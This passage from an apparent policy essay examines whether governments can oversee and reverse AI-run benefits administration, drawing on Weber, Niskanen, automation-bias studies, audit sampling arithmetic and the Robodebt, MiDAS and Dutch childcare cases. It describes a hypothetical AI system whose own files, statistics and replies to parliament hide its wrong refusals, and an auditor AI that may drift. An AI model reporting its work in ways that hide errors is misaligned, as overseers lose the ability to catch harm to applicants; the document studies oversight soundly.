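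Even a small human error rate changes the earlier cost calculation. Suppose caseworkers would wrongly refuse 100 of the 1,000 hard claims a day. Returning all claims to staff would then prevent 200 wrong refusals a day, or 50,000 a year. At 12,000 euros each, that would avoid 600 million euros of harm, which is less than the 700 million that automation saves. A full return would therefore cost more than it saved, however far ahead the government looks. Returning only the hard claims to staff would still be worthwhile, because it costs far less.

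Slow decisions do harm too. In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits. They think AI could shorten the queue by reviewing the documents first. If returning the work to staff lengthened the queue, the delay would harm some applicants more than a wrong refusal they could appeal.

Another reason to want automation to be somewhat hard to reverse is that this can keep a later government from evading the law. Suppose a new government wants to spend less on disability benefits but lacks the votes to amend the statute. If few caseworkers are left, a minister who can switch the system off for a "review" can let claims pile up undecided. Most new applicants then go without benefits, even though the law hasn't changed.

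Schneier and Sanders describe a government that might misuse an off-switch, though they don't discuss off-switches. In their account, the Trump administration fired independent inspectors general, avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, and disrupted Congress's budget decisions while promoting AI. They want independent inspectors, backed by law, and public scrutiny that binds present and future governments.

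A system built to refuse people unlawfully would be as hard to remove as a lawful one, so it matters who can order a reversal and on what grounds. A rule might let a court or parliament stop the system, but not a minister acting alone. It would work only if the judges or inspectors could tell a genuine fault from a pretext, and they would need access to the files and to people who understand them. It would also help if the minister couldn't fire the judges or inspectors.

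### The questions in dispute

Neither side thinks that a government can take the work back without people who can judge cases and have the authority to act. They disagree about whether such people will still be there and how much they could do, which leaves these questions:

- Can overseers find out that a system has drifted without relying on its own reports?
- When a government knows that an automated system is harming people, does it stop the system, and how long does that take?
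- Can a government still find the money and the votes for caseworkers once its budgets and laws assume that they are gone?
- How long does it take to rebuild a workforce that can decide hard cases?
- If the rules an agency actually follows exist only in its software, can anyone recover them?
- Can an agency change over while new claims keep arriving and payments fall due?
- Does a different AI system or supplier give elected authorities back their control, or only a new dependence?
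- When governments have taken work back from contractors and private owners, what made it possible, and would an automated agency have it?
- Can a government design delegation so that it stays reversible, and will it keep paying for that in years when nothing goes wrong?

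## Can overseers judge the system without relying on its own reports?

A minister won't take work back from a system she believes is doing well. In the hypothetical benefits agency, 300 people a day wrongly lose their claims while all three of the ministry's measures improve. Almost everything the minister knows about the agency comes from the agency itself, as it did when people ran it.

### Officials who know more than their masters

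The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), compared a politician in charge of trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought it made little difference whether the officials answered to a parliament, a president or a king. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, but his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Officials also keep what they know secret. In Weber's account, they resist parliamentary investigations because a badly informed parliament is weak.

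Weber described how rulers defended themselves by setting up councils in which one expert kept another in check. He also wrote that a constitutional king could control his experts better than an absolute monarch could, because he learned things from public criticism that his officials hadn't told him.

The economist William Niskanen modeled the problem in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed the model into a book in 1971. A legislature values Q units of a service at B = aQ − bQ², and producing them costs C = cQ + dQ². Only the bureau knows C. The public gains most when value exceeds cost by the largest amount, at Q = (a − c)/2(b + d). But the head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget, so he expands output until value equals cost, at Q = (a − c)/(b + d), which is twice as much. If the legislature's valuation peaks before that point, he stops at the peak,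 and his budget exceeds the cost. In that case, Niskanen wrote, an analyst looking for savings should expect no help from the bureau, because it has no incentive "to either know or reveal" its minimum cost.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that this legislature behaves very oddly, because it tells the bureau the most it would pay and then lets the bureau choose its budget. Real legislatures make the final decision on budgets, and in Miller and Moe's own model, how they organise oversight matters more than the bureau's desire for a larger budget. So the bureau's private knowledge gives it an advantage, but the legislature can reduce that advantage.

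Automation changes what is hidden from overseers. Any member of parliament can read in the contract that the invented agency's AI system costs 100 million euros a year, but they can't see how well it decides claims with foreign records. Niskanen's remark about not wanting to know applies here too, because counting wrong refusals would cost money and make everyone's results look worse. Some of the knowledge also moves to the supplier. Weber thought that only private businesses knew more about their field than officials did, and that a secret was safer in a company's books than in a public file.

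### One author for every record

In an office of 10,000 caseworkers, different people decide claims, compile the statistics and draft the minister's replies to parliament. They may all want to protect the agency, but they make different mistakes, and some occasionally talk to journalists.

Suppose the AI system does all of this work, and a woman applies who used to work abroad for a company that has since closed. The system doesn't request her old records. It notes in her file that there is no evidence of employment, refuses the claim and counts the refusal as a correct decision made within a day. When a member of parliament asks why more people like her are being refused, the system drafts a reply explaining that more applicants are failing to supply evidence. The decision, the file, the statistics and the reply all agree because they depend on the same failure to request her records. This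 can happen without the system deceiving anyone, so overseers can't treat the agreement as confirmation that the refusal was right.

Software allows some checks that a human office doesn't. An agency can log every step the system takes and store the logs where the supplier can't alter them, so an auditor can see, for example, that a letter was never sent. The agency can also test the system as often as it likes with invented claims whose correct outcome it already knows. But someone still has to know that the letter should have been sent, and someone has to write test claims as messy as real ones.

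*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for people's roles in such a system. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance. AI-run administration leaves ministers and their few remaining officials over the loop, and the performance figures they review may well come from the system itself.

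Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department IT official who called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, said the department would have to let the tools do the work "and then report back to us" after the staff cuts. Rojas would keep the agents' privileges minimal and let them run without a person only where an agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside.

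Such limits restrict what an agent can access or change, but they don't show whether its decisions are right. The invented agency's system could have the fewest privileges possible and still wrongly refuse 300 people a day, because writing refusals is one of its assigned tasks.

Other officials disagree about how far people can step back. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wants to keep them in the loop, and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because you remain responsible for what happens. A few months earlier, Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, had said there was no option for some uses "but for the human to get out of the loop", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of his agencies carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and he thinks people will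 always be the bottleneck. He had in mind low-risk tasks, such as asking a haulage company for documents. At the same event, an Energy Department official said her office would never take people out of the loop, and an official from the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid said its work was too complex to replace them.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Human oversight helps only if the overseers notice errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that assume people can do this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that most research gives little reason to expect any of these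 approaches to work.

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Letting people overrule the algorithm often makes decisions worse. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" human involvement defines the term. Green is more worried that a human checker makes a bad system look acceptable and then takes the blame for its mistakes.

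Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A caseworker with the records can check whether an applicant worked abroad for six years, and so should do better than a judge with a risk score. Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. And he is writing about people who decide with the algorithm's advice in front of them, which is a different job from auditing a sample afterwards.

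Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It seems to depend a lot on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. In a benefits office, an official can accept the system's refusal of a claim with a click, but correcting it may mean writing to a foreign pension authority and waiting months.

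Some groups follow wrong AI advice more often than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

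Asking the system to explain itself may not help. Green (2025), in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks*, writes that explanations raise people's trust and make them more likely to accept incorrect advice.

Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In a real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient wrote notes that a classifier could barely distinguish from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that they didn't copy the assessment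 wholesale, but the comparison doesn't measure how often doctors caught a wrong assessment.

The closest work on benefits is a hazard analysis, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which lists ways a system could fail but doesn't measure how often it does. It examines Avola, a tool that advises benefits caseworkers but leaves the final decision to them. Caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems merely to apply the law, and if they miss an error, someone loses money they were entitled to.

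Experienced people who care about the outcome and have time to check seem to resist bad advice best. An agency that automates to save money has reasons to employ fewer of them, and those who stay may lose their skill. The most discussed evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after differed, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

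Experiments on learning also suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's skills, but they are small or artificial. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that when Shen and Tamkin gave an AI assistant to some of 52 novice software engineers, those engineers understood the code less well and were worse at finding bugs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though perhaps weaker solvers simply asked more often. How much people kept reasoning on their own predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise finds that the way people use AI matters and that feedback on their own thinking can reduce their reliance on it. So a checker may keep most of the skill by working out each case before looking at the system's answer, but probably not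 by approving finished refusals all day.

### Deciding 300 cases again

The same practice makes for a better audit. An agency can draw decided claims at random and have people decide them again without seeing what the system decided. If a share p of all decisions is wrong and reviewers recognise every wrong one, the chance of meeting at least one in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 cases and 2% of decisions wrong, the chance is 99.8%. If only 0.1% are wrong, it drops to 26%.

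In the invented agency, an error rate of 0.1% means 20 wrong refusals a day. If the system drifted at a steady pace, it would pass that rate in the first two months. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a year's work for six caseworkers, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. They could check far fewer if they chose where to look. All 20 wrong refusals are among the 1,000 claims a day that are hard to check, so 2% of those claims are wrongly refused, and 300 cases drawn only from that group would give a 99.8% chance of finding one.

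One wrong decision doesn't prove drift, since human offices make mistakes too. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they get 5% of cases wrong, they will disagree with a perfect system about 15 times in 300. The fully drifted system, which gets 1.5% of its decisions wrong, adds only four or five disagreements, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Another experienced caseworker therefore has to settle each disagreement, and the agency has to repeat the review to see a trend.

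None of this is expensive. Even if each case took twice the usual time, 300 cases a month would occupy about 15 caseworkers and cost 1.2 million euros a year, compared with savings of 700 million.

The assumption that reviewers recognise wrong decisions is much harder to satisfy. If they recognise only one in twenty, a 2% error rate is as hard to detect as a 0.1% rate would be with perfect reviewers, and the chance of finding at least one error falls from 99.8% to 26%. If they recognise none, a larger sample doesn't help.

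Suppose an AI system compiled the file of a woman who worked abroad, and she was refused because the file contained no evidence of her employment. A reviewer who relies on that file will apply the law correctly to what it contains and refuse her again. The reviewer can discover the mistake only by telephoning the applicant or writing for the records, so a real check has to start from the original evidence and may take months. The check also fails if nobody at the agency can still decide a case. A reviewer who has never handled a foreign employment record won't know that the law requires the agency to wait for it, and if he asks the AI system what to do, the audit is no longer independent. The agency needs to retain officials who still decide real cases before it can learn anything from reviewing a sample of cases.

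Overseers also have to draw their own sample of cases to review. If the system sends people only the cases it marks as uncertain, as many agencies would prefer for efficiency, reviewers will not see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory experiment with one model and one task, makes the related point that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

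### What outsiders can find out

Courts and tribunals can demand evidence and hear the applicant, so they can learn things the system never recorded. But they hear only the cases people bring. Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may lack the money or knowledge to use it. Rulings can also come very late. Karanicolas warns in The Regulatory Review that one judgment against an unreliable AI component could cast doubt on years of enforcement that relied on it.

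Appeals are more useful as a warning than as a remedy. Once the invented agency has drifted, 300 of its 800 daily refusals of hard claims are wrong. If one in ten refused applicants appeals, the tribunal gets 80 of these appeals a day and should uphold 30. The success rate for appeals on hard claims would then rise from zero to 37.5%, and publishing that rate would reveal the drift without using any of the agency's figures. But if the tribunal relies on the agency's file instead of seeking the records itself, the rate will barely rise.

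An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can connect cases that look unrelated, and is usually free for applicants. But ombudsmen mostly depend on complaints, and an applicant who is told she supplied too little evidence may believe it and not complain. Journalists can also collect cases, but they often get their best material from employees, and an agency with few caseworkers has few people who could tell a reporter that it had stopped sending letters. Exposure also doesn't guarantee that a government will act, as Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, showed.

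Using a second AI system to audit the first would be a modern version of Weber's council, with one expert checking another. If the auditor examined all 20,000 decisions a day, caught 90% of the wrong refusals and wrongly objected to 5% of the correct decisions, it would flag 270 wrong refusals and 985 correct decisions. People would have to tell them apart, but a random sample of 300 flagged cases would include about 65 wrong refusals, compared with four or five in a random sample of 300 from all decisions. That would greatly help a small team of reviewers.

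Using a second system to audit the first works only if the two miss different errors. An auditor that learned from the agency's recent decisions, or that reads only the files the first system wrote, might flag none of the 300. The government could buy the auditor from another supplier and give it access to the original documents. The ministry would also have to avoid judging the auditor by how few objections it raises, or the auditor may drift too.

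### An experiment that could settle it

An agency could test its overseers by planting errors. With the applicants' consent, it could take several hundred old claims, establish the right decisions from the original records, and change some of them to wrongful refusals. One group of reviewers would see the system's file and decision. Another group would judge the claims without seeing the system's decision, and could contact applicants and employers. A second AI system would examine the same claims. The agency would then compare how many planted errors each caught and how many correct decisions each rejected.

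Repeating the test every year would show whether reviewers lose their skill as automation continues. If people working from original evidence still caught most of the planted errors in year 8, the pessimists would be wrong about detection, though perhaps still right about cost. If the catch rate fell to one in twenty, the minister could conclude almost nothing from a clean audit of 300 cases. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The first round of the test would provide that evidence while the agency still had its caseworkers.

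## Do governments stop automated systems once harm is known?

Suppose reviewers do catch the wrong refusals and tell the minister. Past cases offer some evidence about what she would do next. Governments have long used automated decision systems, meaning software, with or without AI, that makes or largely determines decisions about individual people. Some of these systems harmed many people, and official inquiries later worked out who had known about the harm and when.

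The delay between a warning and the end of a practice depends on what counts as a warning. A single angry letter is weak evidence of a problem, so it makes more sense to measure from the day a lawyer, tribunal, ombudsman or responsible official told the government that something was wrong to the day the government gave up the practice. Repaying people usually takes years longer.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services built Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had reported correctly. If she couldn't, it demanded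 money back.

A woman might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. To clear herself, she needs payslips that may be years old, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

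In November 2014, before the first letter went out, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A cabinet committee nevertheless approved the scheme in March 2015 as a budget measure, one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. The text that ministers saw did not mention the averaging or the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing that text.

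By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that the scheme was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with the rollout, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. But according to the same commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had eventually received the 2014 legal advice, but with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since then. The Ombudsman was independent, but the investigation failed because it relied on the department's account of the scheme.

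On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, gave the first of five rulings that explained why Robodebt was unlawful. The government neither appealed nor changed course. Bill Shorten became the responsible minister after his party won the 2022 election. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he complained that the previous government had pretended the tribunal's decisions weren't happening, and said there were at least 424 relevant cases. Shorten was a political opponent of the ministers he was criticising, but the rulings are not in dispute.

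The Australian government was able to ignore hundreds of tribunal rulings because each one settled only one person's debt. The department could cancel that debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that agencies set up a system for alerting senior officials to important cases.

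In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was impermissible. Nobody finalised it or acted on it. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that Holmes thought the draft should at least have led officials to immediately consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. They did so the following year. An official told the minister, Stuart Robert, about this step. The official recalled Robert saying, possibly at the same meeting, that legal advice was merely an opinion until a court declared the law, according to the Royal Commission's report as quoted by the blog North Coast Voices.

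The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the Robodebt scheme's averaging process were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts this way in November, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the scheme's end to 2020, after a Federal Court finding in late 2019, and puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. By then the scheme had charged people over 1.7 billion dollars in unlawful debts, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023).

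The government took five years to stop the scheme after the first legal advice, but only about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. The software did not cause the delay, because the department could have asked for payslips in 2015 as easily as in 2019. The difference in 2019 was that senior ministers could no longer claim the scheme was lawful. This is good evidence that a department can go years without acting on a warning, but it does little to support the idea of lock-in.

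In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June (dates from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that some senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2024 the law firm Gordon Legal used this evidence to appeal against the settlement and seek more compensation (North Coast Voices, *Robodebt state of play in Sept 2024*, 2024).

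The anti-corruption investigation, which ran from April 2025 into 2026, examined six people, including Morrison. It found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions that they or others made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In late 2013 the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had committed fraud. Much like Robodebt, MiDAS wrongly spread people's earnings evenly over time, but over a three-month quarter instead of a year. If someone earned 5,200 dollars in four weeks of work and then claimed benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter, MiDAS spread the wages over all 13 weeks, so she appeared to have earned 400 dollars in every week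 she claimed. MiDAS then treated the discrepancy with what she had reported as fraud, a more serious accusation than having been overpaid. Innocent people got fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It later began reviewing another 28,000 cases. By May 2017 staff had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) describes the 93% as the error rate for determinations made by the computer system, so people may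 have been more involved in the second batch. If so, their involvement reduced errors, but nearly half of the findings reviewed in that batch were still wrong.

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015 and gave those decisions to trained staff. MiDAS had started less than two years earlier, so the delay was shorter than in Australia, whenever the first credible warning came. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) attributes the stop to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. The US Department of Labor also disallowed the quarterly averaging, which accounted for 72% of the reversals. The federal government had power over Michigan's agency, whereas Robodebt was run by Australia's national government, which answered mainly to itself.

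Stopping did not undo the fraud findings people had already received. The state published the 93% figure 16 months after the stop. It completed its reviews only in August 2017, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). To establish what someone had earned in a particular week, staff needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, and employers often didn't supply one. When an employer didn't, the agency reversed the finding. That is a sensible rule for undoing an accusation, but an agency that decided new claims the same way would have to pay everyone whose employer failed to answer.

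In 2017 the state legislature required staff to assess fraud by hand. This returned one kind of decision to staff, but the agency kept the software. Between January 2020 and December 2022, it opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7% of them, partly using rules in MiDAS, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. At the end of that period, some 800,000 cases were open, and the agency had not made payments connected with nearly 80% of them. In December 2023 it was still planning to replace an "antiquated" system from the time of Rick Snyder, who was governor when MiDAS began, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

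### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

People, rather than software, made most of the harmful decisions about childcare allowances in the Netherlands. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays the allowances to parents, used a risk model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones on several dozen indicators. Officials checked the applications it selected by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018 because one indicator used the applicant's nationality.

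The tax authority also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used a childcare provider it suspected of fraud, before looking at their individual cases. In either kind of check, a small fault could cost a family the entire year's allowance, which officials called "all or nothing". If a family received 10,000 euros but failed to pay 200 euros of its own contribution to the childminder, the authority would set the allowance at zero and reclaim all 10,000, although the family had already spent it on childcare.

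The Dutch House of Representatives' first inquiry, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), shows that the law didn't require the authority's strict approach. When the government drafted the law in 2004, its advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet declined, arguing that the authority had to operate like a machine because it made so many payments. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the authority to judge each case on its merits and saw room to reclaim only part of the allowance. The authority chose the strict approach, which he had called "arguable".

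The warnings then came from all over the government:

- In late 2012 officials advised the responsible junior minister, Frans Weekers, not to reclaim every year's allowance from parents at one childcare agency. In December the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full recovery, and the officials reversed their advice.
- In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents whom an agency had misled with offers of free childcare.
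- In late 2014 the tax authority itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. The social affairs ministry did not want to change the rules, and the idea lapsed in 2015.
- In March 2017 the benefits department's technical coordinator recommended compensating several hundred parents in one group case. The managers didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.
- In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same parents and recommended compensation. A month later the government told parliament there was no evidence that they had suffered unnecessarily, an answer the junior minister who gave it later called idiotic.

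The courts made matters worse for most of this period. Each ruling that upheld the strict approach gave officials more reason to think the law required it, and the authority brought some of the cases specifically to get that confirmation. The Council of State did not abandon its earlier rulings until October 2019, after journalists and members of parliament had pressed the issue for months. Two weeks before that, the cabinet had decided to work out proportionate repayments, which took effect on 25 December.

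The benefits department also had a financial incentive to cut allowances. In 2013 it received 25 million euros for extra checks, on condition that it earn the sum back each year by reducing the number of allowances wrongly awarded. Its managers ran the department to meet that target until 2019. Cutting off a family helped to meet the target whether the family had committed fraud or forgotten a signature.

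Between 2012 and 2019 the authority also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. In a random check, 94% of these labels were unjustified by current standards. A memo from February 2016 proposed a crude rule, which needed no computer, to help staff clear 7,000 requests quickly. Anyone who owed more than 3,000 euros would automatically get the label. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal.

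The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each family at least 30,000 euros (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

The Dutch affair suggests that retaining staff is not a sufficient safeguard. The authority had caseworkers throughout, and they read the files, but they had been told to look for fraud and worked under a rule that allowed them no judgment. Their presence therefore protected almost nobody. Several officials objected, but none could change the rule. Staff who can judge a case also need permission to decide it differently.

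### Systems that governments did cancel

Inquiries study disasters, so they give a gloomy picture of how governments respond. Redden, Brand and colleagues, working at the Data Justice Lab with the foundation Carnegie UK, looked instead for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched press reports, government documents and websites in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They found 61 systems and wrote longer case studies of 12, for which they did 23 interviews in total.

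The 61 cases are decent evidence that governments sometimes give up automated systems, but the total overstates how many they gave up. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums, mostly on police use of facial recognition, adopted before any known use, so they reversed nothing. Another 3 systems ended during development and 9 after a pilot. Governments stopped the remaining 31, including Robodebt and MiDAS, after putting them to use.

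The reasons overlap, because most cancellations had several:

| Reason for the cancellation | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
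| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |

Half the cancellations involved an agency's own doubts about whether the system did its job, so officials do not always defend what they bought. Outside pressure also mattered a great deal once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had attracted investigative or critical press coverage. Redden and colleagues say it is hard to tell from documents whether press coverage caused a decision or only came before it.

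In the better cases, decisions to stop look like ordinary good management. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg spent four years trying a program that predicted burglaries and other crimes, invited an outside evaluation and decided not to continue. New Zealand's social development minister dropped a plan to score children's risk of abuse after critics raised concerns. In Illinois, the child welfare department stopped using a similar tool after two years, reportedly because it made errors and alarmed people with stark predictions of a child's death.

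### Why some stops take longer

The delays in the three large cases vary a great deal with the choice of warning:

| Case | Warning | End of the practice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, November 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years |
| Robodebt | First reasoned tribunal ruling, March 2017 | November 2019 | 2 years 8 months |
| Dutch affair | Officials' advice to the junior minister, late 2012 | December 2019 | about 7 years |
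| Dutch affair | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | December 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| MiDAS | Some time after the start in late 2013 | August 2015 | under 2 years |

In the Australian and Dutch cases, the practice ended five to seven years after the internal warning and between two and three years after the warning from an independent body. With only two cases, this difference could easily be chance, and the independent warnings came later and could build on the internal ones.

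A similar delay of five years at the invented benefits agency would mean 375,000 wrong refusals, because the agency wrongly refuses 75,000 people a year once it has fully drifted. Going back to staff would also become more expensive. If the minister first heard of the problem in year 3 and acted in year 8, the one-off cost of the return would have reached 1,500 million euros, three times what it was in year 2.

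Systems are easiest to stop during a pilot. The old way of working usually continues, nobody has rearranged a budget around the new system, and the officials in charge can present cancellation as a result of the trial rather than as a failure. But only 9 of the 61 systems ended at that stage, so agencies either run few real pilots or seldom act on what they learn from them.

Governments seem slower to stop automated systems that bring in money. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch checks all did, and each wrong decision looked like a success in the accounts. A wrong burglary prediction brings in nothing. But revenue can't be the whole explanation, since MiDAS stopped fairly quickly and the Los Angeles police used PredPol, another crime prediction program, from 2009 to 2020. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to document the assumptions behind the savings they promise and show them to the finance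 department, which would at least let someone ask how much of the expected money people really owed.

Most legal challenges to the cancelled systems succeeded. Redden and colleagues count ten, apart from city bans. Eight succeeded, one was pending, and the government gave up before the hearing in the other. These figures can't be used to estimate a claimant's chances, because a list of cancelled systems leaves out lawsuits that failed and let the system continue. Dutch parents lost in court for years. Australians won at the tribunal, but until late 2019 no ruling covered everyone. The outcome seems to depend on whether a court is able and willing to condemn the practice as a whole.

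The study's tables don't cover staffing, so it is harder to compare. Michigan had trained staff, so it could move fraud decisions to them. None of the three large cases shows what happens when an agency has let its caseworkers go.

All of this evidence is subject to selection bias. Inquiries and lists of cancellations omit systems whose harm nobody has discovered. A system that still runs despite good warnings has no end date, so measuring only those that stopped makes governments look quicker than they are. On the other hand, an office that switches a program off within days of noticing a fault rarely makes the news, and royal commissions don't investigate it. Few governments kept public registers of their systems in 2020, so nobody can say what share of harmful systems the 61 represent.

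### What carries over to AI

None of these systems was an AI agent that handles a claim from start to finish. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. The Dutch model learned from data, but it selected files for people to check.

Averaging was simple enough that a lawyer could condemn it in 2014 from a description of the plan, before it had harmed anyone, because the formula plainly contradicted the statute. The invented agency's system has no such formula. Its written instructions match the law, and the fault shows up only in how it treats claims with foreign records. The first credible warning would probably come later than it did in Australia and be easier to dispute.

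Stopping was also easier for Australia and Michigan because people kept receiving benefits when Australia gave up averaging and Michigan took fraud findings away from MiDAS. The immediate cost was that the governments collected less money. The invented agency would find it harder to stop because new claims would keep arriving. Its position would be closer to that of an employer that can't stop its payroll program, such as Canada's Phoenix, however badly the program works.

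The warnings came from people: lawyers, tribunal members, a technical coordinator and officials who thought a penalty too harsh. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency consult frontline staff on new programs, give them better ways to report problems and have senior managers spend time in frontline jobs. AI-run administration would have hardly any frontline staff to consult. It would also have fewer officials who could mislead an ombudsman, which is an advantage, but Robodebt's investigators learned what had happened by questioning more than 40 witnesses and reading thousands of documents that officials had written to one another. With fewer officials, there would be less evidence of this kind.

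## Budgets and laws that assume the staff are gone

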